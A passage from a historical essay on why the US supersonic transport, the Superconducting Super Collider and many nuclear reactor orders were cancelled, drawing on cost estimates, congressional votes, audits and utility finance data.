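To keep the plane economical, the FAA let it grow to a design weight of 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target. Engineers now expected a sonic boom of 2.0 pounds per square foot in cruise and 3.5 during acceleration. The acceleration boom would be more than double the strongest average that Oklahoma City had experienced. An anonymous official had already told the *New York Times* in October 1966, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

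The expected costs to airlines and the government also rose. Bugos puts the expected price of each aircraft for airlines at $10–15 million in 1963, $37 million around the time Boeing won, and $60–80 million by 1971. The government was paying to develop prototypes, and its costs grew partly because the manufacturers negotiated their share down from 25 percent to 10. By April 1967 officials expected the government to spend $1,144 million on prototypes and flight tests, about 50 percent more than Kennedy's limit.

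### A campaign run from a home office

Organised opposition began in March 1967, when William Shurcliff and the Harvard biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff, who helped run a particle accelerator in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had read an article against supersonic airliners by the Swedish aviation expert Bo Lundberg and then found that nobody was organising against the American plane.

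Shurcliff ran the league in his spare time and posted its newsletters with an addressing machine he had built in his attic from wood, hinges and rubber bands. The league grew to about 4,000 members. He sent press releases to some 200 newspapers, with maps of the "bang zones" where people would regularly hear booms, and his handbook on the subject sold more than 100,000 copies. After he and a few others spent $7,000 on newspaper advertisements, an anonymous reader sent them $10,000. Primack and von Hippel report that the league's members provided most of the money for the campaign against the American SST.

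### The reviews of 1969

Nixon took office in January 1969 and ordered two reviews. A committee of senior officials from several departments carried out the first, and its panels were mostly scathing. One concluded that the threat from Concorde was not materialising. Another found that a very high percentage of people who heard the sonic booms would consider them intolerable. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, wrote to the committee's chairman that the government should not subsidise a plane that had neither commercial appeal nor public acceptance.

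The physicist Richard Garwin led a panel of outside experts in the second review. The panel recommended that the government end the development contracts and withdraw its support.

Nixon announced in September that he would continue the program because he wanted the United States to keep leading the world in air transport. To reassure critics, his Transportation Secretary promised that the plane would not fly at supersonic speed over the country. The administration tried to keep both reviews secret. DuBridge changed his position and told Congress that he now shared the president's faith in American industry. "Congressman, I am a soldier," he explained to Representative Sidney Yates of Illinois.

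### The decision moves to Congress

Nixon had settled the matter within the executive branch, but Congress still had to approve the money. Congress had never stopped the programme. In a 1967 Senate vote the opponents got only 19 votes, and Warren Magnuson of Washington, Boeing's home state, boasted that he could have won over half of those if he had needed them. He and the state's other senator, Henry Jackson, chaired committees and subcommittees that controlled billions of dollars of other spending, so their colleagues had good reason not to oppose them. Late in 1969 Congress approved the SST's money by another wide margin. Representative Henry Reuss had by then forced the release of the review committee's papers, but they made almost no difference to the vote.

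In 1970 opponents made the issue hard to ignore. Laurence Moss, a young engineer who had worked on transport policy as a White House fellow, brought the campaign groups together in the Coalition Against the SST. The coalition helped persuade fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, to publish statements against the plane. Garwin's report remained secret until August 1971, but he accepted invitations to testify before Congress. He said one SST taking off would make as much noise as fifty jumbo jets taking off at once.

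The dispute over the upper atmosphere started late. In May 1970 Russell Train, who chaired Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality, told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that 500 supersonic airliners could eventually increase water vapour in the upper atmosphere by as much as 50 to 100 percent, which might warm the earth's surface and destroy some of the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. William Magruder, who directed the SST programme at the Department of Transportation, replied that August that there was no evidence that significant harm was likely. In 1971 Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, argued that nitrogen oxides in the exhaust seriously threatened ozone. Primack and von Hippel later judged that water vapour was perhaps less of a problem than it had first seemed. So Congress was deciding before scientists knew which exhaust gas mattered most. Supporters could also argue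 that two prototypes would do no harm, but a whole fleet might, and Bugos notes that the programme tied the prototypes to production.

The House approved the money that May by only 176 votes to 172, according to Primack and von Hippel. Environmental groups then pressed Senate candidates for a position before the November elections, and many senators who had voted for the SST came out against it. Some of them may have been more willing to oppose it because they thought it would survive anyway. Senator William Proxmire had tried to stop the programme several times and had always lost heavily.

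On December 3, 1970, the Senate voted 52 to 41 to cut off the programme's funds. As a compromise, the House and Senate agreed to fund it until the end of March 1971 and to hold a separate vote on it before then. An aide to Magnuson later said that trading favours works when the public is not paying attention, but that by this time the public was paying attention.

On March 18, 1971, the House voted on Yates's proposal to delete $134 million for the prototypes. Opponents of the plane won the first count by 218 to 204, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back*, though the League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971) gives the count as 217 to 204. They then won a roll-call vote by 215 to 204. Six days later, the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring the money, according to the voting database Voteview.

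### The revival of May 1971

Supporters made one more attempt on May 12, when the House unexpectedly voted to take $85.3 million intended for closing the programme and use it to keep the work going until June 30. Boeing and General Electric received the same total when the programme ended, $52.1 million for Boeing and $33.2 million for General Electric. Since the government would have to pay them if it stopped, supporters could argue that continuing was no more expensive than quitting.

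But the money would pay for only seven weeks of work. Estimates of the cost of finishing the prototypes ranged from $200 million to $1 billion, and Primack and von Hippel think a restart would probably have required new engines as well. The closing costs had helped justify a short extension, but they were much smaller than the likely cost of finishing. On May 19 the Senate rejected the plan 58 to 37, a margin of 21 votes compared with five in March, according to Voteview. Some supporters tried to continue with private money, but airlines, manufacturers and banks showed too little interest.

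### Economics, noise or distrust?

Historians disagree about what defeated the SST. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, considers sonic booms the key to the opponents' victory. Horwitch's *Clipped Wings* (1982) describes a grass-roots movement that stopped a plane government and industry experts had hardly thought to question. Primack and von Hippel think that Congress cancelled the plane mainly because it had better uses for the money, and that expert testimony about the plane's poor economics was decisive.

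Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 members of Congress, concentrating on those who had changed sides. From their replies and reports of the time, he concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental arguments could have stopped the plane alone. The members replied some three years after the votes and might have remembered their motives as more principled than they were, but the order of events supports Bell's conclusion. The Stanford Research Institute had found "no economic justification" for an SST in the study that supplied Kennedy's own market estimates, yet Congress funded the plane for years, so weak economics alone cannot explain why it was cancelled in 1971. By then unemployment and a tight budget had made the cost harder to defend, and the environmental movement had given members a reason to examine it.

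The two objections also reinforced each other. Nixon's administration promised to keep supersonic flights away from American land, which met the main complaint about booms but removed many of the routes the FAA had counted on. Enke's group had warned in 1965 that the American plane needed a large supersonic market. The group expected little competition from Concorde if routes were unrestricted, but if booms limited the routes, Concorde could take about a quarter of the American plane's sales. Because the booms threatened the plane's sales, they may have mattered even to members of Congress who voted on cost.

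Distrust of experts explains less of the cancellation. Opponents relied on experts, including Garwin, Moss and the fifteen economists, and supporters had their own. In December 1970 Nixon's new science adviser and 34 scientists and engineers publicly criticised the Senate's vote. The public had better reasons to distrust the officials in charge, who hid unfavourable reviews and, as Garwin told Congress, relaxed the contract's requirements each time Boeing failed to meet them.

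Local spending helps to explain why the programme lasted so long. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen, Noll and colleagues, 1991) examines the SST alongside other federal attempts to develop commercial technology. "Pork barrel" spending is public money that legislators direct to their own districts. Washington State's senators had much to gain and could reward colleagues who helped them. But by Eads's figures most states were net losers, so once voters were paying attention, few members of Congress outside the aerospace regions had a local reason to defend the plane.

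Primack and von Hippel think the government might have cancelled the SST between 1964 and 1968 if the public had heard from competent critics sooner. They may be right, but better information alone would probably not have been enough. Congress could read the review committee's damning conclusions in late 1969 and still voted to fund the plane.

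## Why did Congress cancel the Superconducting Super Collider?

The Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) was a giant particle accelerator that the US Department of Energy began building in Texas. Congress cancelled it in October 1993, when it was one-fifth complete and had cost about $2 billion. Unlike the supersonic airliner, it would not have disturbed people with noise. Roy Schwitters, who directed the laboratory, recalled strong local support, even from people who had lost their homes to the project.

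### The machine

Physicists study the basic constituents of matter by colliding particles and recording what comes out. Higher energies let them produce heavier particles. The SSC's designers planned to send two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 54-mile tunnel and collide them at an energy of 40 trillion electron volts (TeV), about 20 times what Fermilab, the leading American accelerator laboratory, could reach.

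Four smaller accelerators would have accelerated the protons in stages, the last of them to 2 TeV, before they entered the main ring. There, about 8,300 magnets would have bent the beams around the tunnel and another 1,700 would have focused them. The magnets had to be cooled to near absolute zero for their wire to become superconducting, which means it carries current without resistance. These figures come from *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule* (1993), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.

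Physicists particularly wanted to find the Higgs boson, a particle that would help explain why other particles have mass. They didn't know how heavy it was, so they needed to search a wide range of masses. Protons are made of smaller particles that each carry only part of the proton's energy, so with a 40 TeV collider physicists could look for new particles only up to about 2 to 4 TeV.

### A case built on American leadership

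An advisory panel recommended building the SSC in July 1983. In *The SSC*, Glashow and Lederman (1985) defended it on grounds of "challenge, spinoff, pride, and duty". They complained that most recent discoveries in their field had come from abroad, and listed the accelerators Europe was building. But they presented the SSC as a decision the country could get wrong, and wrote that history would record whether "we chose to turn our backs or to thrust onward".

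Other supporters made similar arguments. Cronin (1986), in *The case for the super collider*, wrote that physicists would need the machine for their field to advance further. In the 1989 House debate, supporters called it essential to American superiority in science, according to The Scientist's *SSC Debate*. The House Appropriations Committee called the SSC "the next logical, meaningful and significant step" in high-energy physics, a phrase close to Kennedy's description of the supersonic airliner. The American Institute of Physics's *Victim of House Budget Balancing War, SSC Now Faces Uncertain Fate* (1992) quotes the committee's report.

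These supporters said that physics needed the machine and that America should lead, but none of them claimed that the machine would be built whatever Congress decided. A member of Congress could accept both arguments and still think the price too high.

### From $4.4 billion to $11 billion

| Date | Estimated cost | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | about $3 billion | Early figure from physicists |
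| January 1987 | $4.4 billion in 1988 dollars, or $5.3 billion with inflation | President Reagan approved the project |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion | Congress funded construction |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion | Design changes, including new magnets |
| May 1993 | more than $11 billion | $1.2 billion in omitted costs and at least $1.6 billion for a three-year delay |

In an essay on the debate among physicists, Pell takes the $3 billion figure from Glashow and Lederman's article. That figure may have covered only the accelerator, because the 1987 estimate allowed $3.2 billion for building the accelerator and added detectors and research separately.

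The $4.4 billion estimate reported in 1987 in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Plans 'Supercollider'* leaves out inflation, which the later totals include. With inflation included, the expected cost roughly doubled in six years, from $5.3 billion to $11 billion.

Congress had good warning before construction began that the collider could exceed its budget. Webre (1988), in *Risks and Benefits of Building the Superconducting Super Collider*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, examined the four accelerators the Department of Energy had built in the 1980s. Two had stayed roughly on budget, but the average cost increase across the four was 46 percent. Adding 46 percent to the SSC estimate gave $6.4 billion in 1988 dollars. This crude method worked well, since the department's own 1991 estimate, with most of the inflation removed, was roughly $7 billion in 1990 dollars. Webre also reported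 that only two of the first eight prototype bending magnets had been even partially successful.

Much of the 1991 cost increase came from redesigning the magnets after physicists refined their calculations of how many protons the beams would lose. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013) puts the extra cost at about $2 billion and notes that the project's scientific leaders could have avoided it by accepting a smaller ring and a lower energy, but they refused.

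The 1993 increase had two main causes. Rezendes (1993), in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, told a House subcommittee on GAO's behalf that the department had left out $1.2 billion in costs that it expected to cover with money from elsewhere. Most of this was for the detectors and for running the smaller accelerators before the main ring opened. The department replied that it had always left such costs out of its accelerator estimates, so it already knew about this part of the increase before it was added to the published total.

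President Clinton's first budget spread construction over three more years to reduce the annual bill. This raised the total cost because the laboratory would have to pay its overheads for longer while prices rose. The laboratory calculated that if annual federal funding were capped at $650 million, it would need another 18 months and $570 million. With a cap of $550 million, overheads and inflation would consume most of the money after 2000, and it would never finish the collider. Clinton's plan provided $551 million in 1995 and only slightly more in each of the next two years. It depended on a jump to $812 million in 1998, which a later Congress would have had to approve.

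### Trouble keeping accounts

The main contractor was Universities Research Association (URA), a nonprofit formed by 79 universities. It had the scientists but had to create its management and accounting procedures during construction. Its contract required a system that compared the money spent with the work completed. URA gave the system low priority and produced its first monthly report in December 1992, almost four years after winning the contract.

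The figures were still unreliable. URA's accounts for October 1992 showed net savings of $2.1 million, but GAO found that known cost increases would have turned this into a deficit of $19.9 million. The subcontractor in charge of tunnels and buildings was 51 percent over budget and 19 percent behind schedule. At that rate, it would overrun its $1.25 billion budget by about $630 million.

The department objected that it was too early in the project for such trends to mean much. That was a reasonable caution about the $630 million, but it did not excuse URA's bookkeeping. In July 1991 URA signed two magnet contracts for about $117 million more than the budget allowed. It expected later savings to cover the difference and did not begin formally recognising the extra cost until April 1993.

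AIP's *Pessimistic Report Issued by GAO on SSC* (1993) predicted that opponents would cite GAO's audit of the collider for the rest of the year, and they did. In the June House debate, Representative Marge Roukema of New Jersey listed GAO's complaints and called the collider an "$11 billion toy" for a select group of physicists, according to AIP's *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993).

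### The search for foreign money

The Department of Energy expected foreign governments to pay $1.7 billion of the collider's estimated $8.25 billion cost. By December 1992 it had received about $15 million. India had pledged $50 million in total, and no other country that officials approached had promised money. In January 1993 the department told Congress it was confident of receiving only $400 million by 1999. Federal taxpayers would have to pay the remaining $1.3 billion unless the department found another source.

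American officials had made the request for foreign money harder to grant. The day after Reagan approved the SSC, his energy secretary, John Herrington, described it as "an American project" under American leadership, even though his department planned to seek as much foreign money as possible. Burton Richter, then director of the Stanford accelerator laboratory, later called it a very bad mistake to settle the design before inviting partners. Foreign governments were being asked to help pay for a machine they had little say in designing. European governments also had their own collider to consider at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva.

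That left Japan as the main hope. American delegations had visited since 1984, but disputes over the car trade repeatedly hindered the talks. When President Bush went to Tokyo in early 1992, the Japanese expected him to ask the prime minister directly for a contribution. He fell ill during the visit, the talks produced nothing, and Japan put off a decision as Bush's chances of re-election faded. Each government was waiting for the other to commit. The Japanese doubted that Washington would finish the machine, and the lack of a Japanese contribution gave Congress another reason to abandon it.

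### Losing states and divided physicists

More than half the states took steps to enter the competition for the site, so many members of Congress initially had a local reason to support the project. Texas won in November 1988 after offering $1 billion, more than any other state. Seven months later, the House voted 330 to 93 against a proposal to cut the collider's construction money. Losing the site evidently did not immediately turn members from the other states against the project, though it may have left them with little reason to defend it once money became scarce.

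Local interests influenced some members of Congress. Senator J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana opposed the collider until General Dynamics planned a magnet factory in his state. Kevles's *Good-bye to the SSC* describes how Johnston then became the project's most important ally in the Senate and developed a sincere enthusiasm for the Higgs boson. By 1993 supporters could point to some 20,000 contracts spread across most of the country, but, as with the supersonic airliner, the contracts didn't guarantee enough votes.

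Physicists in other fields also objected. Webre had calculated that high-energy physicists made up about 3 percent of scientists in basic research but already received 6.6 percent of its federal funding. The SSC would more than double that share. In 1990 Congress capped federal spending in broad categories and prohibited transfers between them, so more money for the collider could mean less for other research. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate who studied solids and liquids, had told Congress in 1989 that his field produced far more practical benefits per dollar.

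Exaggerated claims made the dispute worse. A deputy energy secretary told a congressional committee that work on the SSC's magnets had made magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) possible. Nicolaas Bloembergen, another Nobel laureate, wrote in reply that MRI "would be alive and well today even if Fermilab had never existed".

In 1991 the department asked a panel of advisers how to absorb a cut of up to 10 percent in high-energy physics funding. The panel chose to protect the SSC, which could have meant cuts of around 9 to 13 percent at existing laboratories. Stanley Wojcicki, who chaired the main advisory panel, complained that the department was in effect asking physicists how to bring about the "demise" of their own research.

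### The votes of 1992 and 1993

The main votes below come from Voteview, AIP's record of the June 1993 debate and AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993).

| Date | Chamber | For the collider | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 28, 1989 | House | 330 | 93 | Voteview |
| July 10, 1991 | Senate | 62 | 37 | Voteview |
| June 17, 1992 | House | 181 | 232 | Voteview |
| August 3, 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 | Voteview |
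| June 24, 1993 | House | 150 | 280 | AIP |
| September 30, 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 | Voteview |
| October 19, 1993 | House | 143 | 282 | AIP |

The 1992 House vote surprised both sides. A few days earlier, opponents had counted fewer than 200 votes for ending the project. But the House had just narrowly rejected a constitutional amendment requiring a balanced budget, and the SSC was the most conspicuous item in the first spending bill after that. Leon Panetta, who chaired the House Budget Committee, said members wanted to show that they could deal with the deficit themselves. Joe Barton, whose Texas district included the collider, had led the campaign for the amendment. He complained that his colleagues wanted "a budget scalp" to show voters.

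The Senate restored the money that year, and its version prevailed in the final bill. The November elections brought 113 new members into the House, many of them sent to cut spending. In June 1993 the House voted against the collider by a much larger margin, the same week it spared the space station by one vote.

Johnston won again in the Senate, and the committee that reconciled the two chambers' bills kept the full $640 million for the collider. This time, opponents in the House defeated a motion that would have avoided a direct vote, then sent the bill back with instructions to end the project. AIP's *It's Over* (1993) reports that the committee gave in on October 21 and redirected the $640 million to closing the site. A majority of the House had opposed the collider for 16 months, but could stop it only by rejecting the committee's compromise.

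### Why past spending did not save it

GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (April 1992) suggested that Congress was more likely to keep paying as the investment grew and construction advanced. But two months later, the House voted to stop paying. By October 1993, the federal government had spent about $1.6 billion on construction, and Texas had contributed $279 million, plus land and services. Finishing the collider would cost at least another $9 billion, far more than the 1987 estimate for the whole machine. Regardless of what had already been spent, finishing made sense only if the collider was worth that additional cost.

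Closing the project was also cheaper than it first appeared. Officials initially guessed that it might cost $1.1 billion. By March 1994 they had lowered the estimate to $568 million, excluding Texas's claim for a $539 million refund, according to GAO's *Additional Funds for Terminating the Super Collider Are Not Justified* (1994). The Department of Energy considered ending 1,278 subcontracts and kept only two, which were cheaper to finish than to cancel. One needed another $544,000 of work but would have cost about $632,000 to cancel.

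### Too big to manage, or too expensive for the times?

*Tunnel Visions* (2015), a history of the SSC by the historians Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, argues that physicists committed themselves to a machine they could not manage or defend. At 40 TeV it was too large for an existing laboratory, so they had to build a new organisation on an empty site. The Department of Energy brought in engineers from the defence industry, who clashed with the physicists. According to the book, a machine half as powerful, or an extension of Fermilab for about $1 billion, would probably have survived.

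Kevles puts more emphasis on politics. During the Cold War, particle physicists received generous funding partly because their work might produce another discovery as important to national security as the atomic bomb. The collapse of the Soviet Union weakened that argument just as the deficit became a major political issue. The two accounts overlap. *The great high-energy write-off* (Robinson, 2015) lists the end of the Cold War among the causes given in *Tunnel Visions*, along with poor management and rising costs.

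The timing of the votes suggests that budget politics caused the first defeat. The House supported the collider by 87 votes in 1991 and opposed it by 51 in 1992. The official cost was about $8.25 billion at both votes, and GAO did not publish its most damaging audit until February 1993. Between the votes, the recession deepened, Japan failed to commit and the fight over a balanced budget grew. Representative Jim Slattery of Kansas, who proposed the 1993 amendment, said that members might not have needed to worry so much about such projects without a $300 billion deficit.

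The direct effect of the Cold War's end is harder to see. The Senate's majority for the collider grew from 25 votes to 30 between July 1991 and August 1992, although the Soviet Union had dissolved in the meantime. None of the nine representatives whom AIP quotes from the June 1993 debate mentioned defence or the Soviet threat. The end of the Cold War may only have taken away an argument that supporters would once have used.

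By the second House defeat, the estimate had passed $11 billion, the audits were public and more than a quarter of the members were new, so the votes alone cannot show how much mismanagement mattered and how much budget politics did. Riordan and his co-authors explain why the project was so vulnerable. Its size made it hard to run and expensive to delay, and it needed a new appropriation every year. CERN's Large Hadron Collider later survived large overruns under different arrangements. Their claim that a smaller American machine would have survived is less certain. The Department of Energy had already abandoned Isabelle, a much smaller collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, after repeated technical problems.

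## Why were so many American nuclear reactors cancelled?

Congress could end the supersonic airliner and the collider by refusing to pay for them. But no single vote could have ended the expansion of nuclear power, because dozens of electric utilities, most of them private companies, ordered the reactors separately and raised much of the money from investors. American utilities and government agencies ordered 259 reactors from 1953 onwards and had cancelled 124 of them, almost half, by the end of 2003, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* (2023) points out that the abandoned plans add up to more generating capacity than all the country's operating, retired and prospective reactors combined.

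### "Too cheap to meter"

Lewis Strauss chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1954 he told a meeting of science writers that their children could expect "electrical energy too cheap to meter" at home. Some defenders of the industry later argued that he meant fusion, which the Commission was then studying in secret. The historian Thomas Wellock, in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. When reporters asked Strauss a few days after the speech about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), he repeated the prediction.

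Utility executives disliked the phrase "too cheap to meter." The president of Cleveland's electric company called it a myth, because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, somebody would have to pay for the power station and the wires. Sam Altman revived the phrase in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, where he wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp." The same objection applies to his claim, since even a very low price per answer would have to cover the cost of the data centres.

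Strauss's remark probably led to few reactor orders. The Commission's official forecasts better show what people in the business expected. In 1962 it projected 40,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980, and the country passed that level in 1976. But the Commission kept raising its projections as orders came in, which Resources' *Atomic Power Plants* noted in 1967. By the early 1970s the Commission expected about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the United States had 104 that year, which produced a fifth of its electricity.

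### The rush of orders

The boom in reactor orders began in December 1963, when a New Jersey utility announced that it would buy a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek from General Electric. The company agreed to build the entire plant for a fixed price, adjusted only for inflation. Utilities soon bought eight more of these "turnkey" plants. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, write that these sales strengthened the impression that commercial nuclear power had arrived. Within four years of the Oyster Creek announcement, utilities had ordered 75 large reactors.

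The turnkey price was what General Electric was willing to charge, not necessarily what a plant cost to build. Utilities bought the next generation of reactors without a guaranteed price, so they bore the risk of overruns. By 1967 they were also ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when the largest in operation produced 255, so engineers had to extrapolate safety and reliability from much smaller plants.

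The Commission raised its forecasts because utilities were ordering reactors, and each new forecast gave other utilities another reason to order. This looks like the process Van Lente described, in which a promise becomes a requirement.

### An error that grew for ten years

From 1960 to 1972, American electricity demand grew by 7.1 percent a year. According to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1984), most utilities forecast demand by extending this trend. Their forecasts did not account for economic growth or the price of electricity. From 1973 to 1982, demand grew by only 2.6 percent a year.

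A small difference in growth rates matters a great deal when a plant takes ten years to build. Suppose a utility starts with demand of 100 and has just enough capacity to meet it. After ten years, 7 percent growth gives

100 × 1.07¹⁰ = 197,

while 2.5 percent growth gives

100 × 1.025¹⁰ = 128.

A system built for the first figure has 54 percent more capacity than it needs for the second. The utility planned to add 97 units of capacity but needs only 28, so it could cancel more than two-thirds of its new construction. If plants took four years to build instead of ten, the same mistake would leave it with a surplus of 19 percent.

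Growth in electricity demand slowed for reasons that past trends did not show. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 raised fuel costs and helped slow the economy. Electricity prices, which had fallen for two decades, rose about 4 percent a year faster than inflation between 1970 and 1982. The utilities' construction costs probably contributed to those increases, which gave customers a reason to use less of the power that the new plants would supply.

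Utilities lowered their demand forecasts every year from the mid-1970s, but for a time many regarded the slowdown as a temporary anomaly. Their reserve margin, the share of capacity above peak demand, rose from 21 percent in 1973 to a high of about 37 percent, and was still around 33 percent in 1982 after scores of cancellations. *Electric Utilities*, a paper in the Ford Presidential Library, describes talk of possible power shortages at a time when reserves far exceeded the recommended level. As late as September 1984, *Commission Treatment of Overcapacity in the Electric Power Industry* (Kaufman, Kelly and Hemphill, 1984) found that many utilities still had a large surplus.

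### Cancellations before Three Mile Island

The Energy Information Administration's annual figures show that the nuclear boom ended before March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. People often date the end of the boom to that accident.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1953–1965 | 29 | 0 |
| 1966–1971 | 109 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
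| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 |

Utilities cancelled 53 reactors before 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, and orders collapsed in 1975. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*, utilities had postponed 70 reactors by the end of September 1974 because demand was lower than expected and capital was expensive.

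The accident did make matters worse. Regulators issued no operating licences for ten months, and then refused to license any plant without an approved evacuation plan. Investors also saw a new kind of risk. Time's *Four years after the big scare, nuclear power remains troubled* quotes Eric Van Loon of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, as saying the accident showed that "a $2 billion investment could disintegrate in 30 seconds".

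The number of cancelled reactors depends on the definition. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) lists 100 cancellations by the end of 1982, and counts a reactor as cancelled if a utility had ordered its steam supply system and then decided not to finish the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982) counted 55 between fiscal year 1975 and December 1981, because it left out announced or ordered reactors that had not reached its formal review.

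Builders had started work on only 18 of the 100 reactors in the 1983 study. Utilities spent about $10 billion on all 100, nearly 7 percent of their spending on power plant construction in that period. A utility that dropped a reactor before construction lost what it had spent on planning and paid some contract penalties. It had far less to write off than the owner of Shoreham, which kept building until the plant was essentially complete.

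### Long construction and expensive money

Slow growth in demand explains why utilities needed fewer power stations, but not why most of the ones they cancelled were nuclear. Over the same eleven years, they cancelled only 39 units designed to burn coal or other fossil fuels, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors.

Nuclear plants cost more and took longer to build than other power plants, so rising interest rates added most to their cost. A utility with a good but not top credit rating paid 4.7 percent on new bonds in 1965 and 13.4 percent in 1980. If it borrowed $100 at the start of a ten-year project and let the interest accumulate, it would owe $158 at the lower rate and $352 at the higher one. The actual increase in borrowing costs was smaller, because utilities spread their spending over the whole project and part of the higher rate only made up for inflation,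 but it was still largest for the plants that took longest to finish.

In most states, customers did not start paying for a plant until it produced electricity. Until then, the utility recorded a return on the money tied up in construction, which it would collect later. By 1981, unfinished plants made up a quarter of all utility assets, and almost half of the utilities' reported return on equity was this uncollected income. But they still had to pay interest and dividends in cash.

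Selling shares was unattractive because it hurt existing shareholders. In 1981 the average utility's stock sold for about 70 percent of the value of the assets behind it, so to raise $100, a company had to sell shares backed by about $143 of existing assets. Managers could protect shareholders by building less. The 1983 study concluded that some utilities cancelled reactors because they needed to repair their finances, even though those reactors might have saved customers billions of dollars over their lifetimes, particularly in regions that burned a lot of expensive oil.

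The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, had no such trouble raising money. It still cancelled four reactors in August 1982, after lower forecasts of electricity demand indicated that it would not need new plants for many years.

### State commissions and the cost of stopping

State utility commissions decide what private electric companies may charge. They could hurt a nuclear project by refusing to raise rates, and in some states a siting authority could block it outright. States denied certificates to six of the 100 reactors.

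Even a plant that would save customers money could be hard for a commission to approve. The Office of Technology Assessment gave the example of a $2 billion reactor that replaces an old oil-fired plant. In the first year, customers pay $471 million in capital charges and save $263 million on fuel, so their bills rise by $208 million. By the fifth year the savings exceed the charges, and over the reactor's life customers save a substantial amount overall. But many states had shortened commissioners' terms to four or five years, so a commissioner might take the blame for the increase and leave office before the net savings began.

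Commissions also decided who paid for a cancelled plant, and their decisions often made it easier for utilities to stop building. The Energy Information Administration looked at expensive cancellations at 21 sites, and at 16 of them at least one commission let the utility recover part of its loss. Typically the utility charged customers over about ten years for the money it had spent, but earned no profit on the amount not yet recovered. It also deducted the loss from its taxable income. In the agency's middle estimate for this arrangement, investors bore 28 percent of the cost, customers 30 percent and taxpayers 43 percent.

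A company that postponed a reactor had to keep paying to maintain a site that earned nothing, while one that cancelled could soon start recovering its money. The agency noted that the tax deduction gave utilities an incentive to abandon plants that were further along in construction than those they would otherwise have abandoned. These rules lowered the threshold for giving up, which the penalty for stopping had raised in the earlier sunk-cost example.

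Investors could not count on every state to let utilities charge customers for cancelled reactors. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled that state law did not let utilities charge customers for abandoned projects. Oregon voters passed a measure against charging customers for property that wasn't providing service, and the state's commissioner made two companies deduct the loss on their cancelled reactors from shareholders' equity.

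### The Washington bond default

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities in the Pacific Northwest, set out to build five reactors at once. By the early 1980s the expected cost of all five had passed $24 billion, according to Power Magazine, and the group could not sell enough bonds to finish them. It cancelled units 4 and 5 in January 1982, when they were 25 and 17 percent complete.

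A publicly owned utility has no shareholders to absorb a loss. In April 1983 the Energy Information Administration wrote that customers of such utilities would have to pay the full cost of cancelled plants, since the only alternative was to default on the bonds, which could be disastrous for future borrowing. The lenders seemed well protected, because eighty-eight local utilities had signed contracts to pay for units 4 and 5 whether or not the reactors ever produced power.

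In June 1983 Washington State's Supreme Court ruled that the state's local utilities had never had the legal authority to promise the payments that the Washington Public Power Supply System needed to repay bonds for its reactors. Without that income, the Supply System defaulted on about $2.2 billion that summer, the largest municipal default in American history up to then. It finished only one of its five reactors.

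The bondholders had relied on a guarantee that would hold even if nobody needed the electricity. While everyone expected demand to double every ten years, the guarantee looked like a formality, and few people had reason to test it in court. The default came years after orders collapsed, so it cannot have caused the collapse, but it showed that public utilities that could set their own rates could run out of money too.

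### The Clinch River breeder reactor

The forecast of 1,000 reactors also supported a separate government project to develop breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they consume by turning a common form of uranium into plutonium. A breeder costs more to build than an ordinary reactor, so it makes economic sense only if uranium is scarce. In 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission predicted that the country would use up its cheap fossil fuels within a century, and argued that breeders were essential. According to Holl and colleagues, in 1965 the Commission made a breeder cooled by liquid metal its highest priority in reactor development. The demonstration plant was to be built on the Clinch River in Tennessee.

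In the early 1970s, officials expected the plant to cost about $400 million. By the early 1980s, the estimate had passed $3 billion. The utilities had promised a fixed contribution of just over $250 million, so the government had to cover nearly all of the increase.

The expected uranium shortage did not occur, largely because utilities had cancelled so many of the reactors that would have used it. At the end of 1983, American suppliers and power companies held 192 million pounds of uranium oxide, more than five times what the country's reactors loaded in 1991, when many more were running. The average price from domestic suppliers fell from about $38 a pound in 1983 to less than $16 in 1990.

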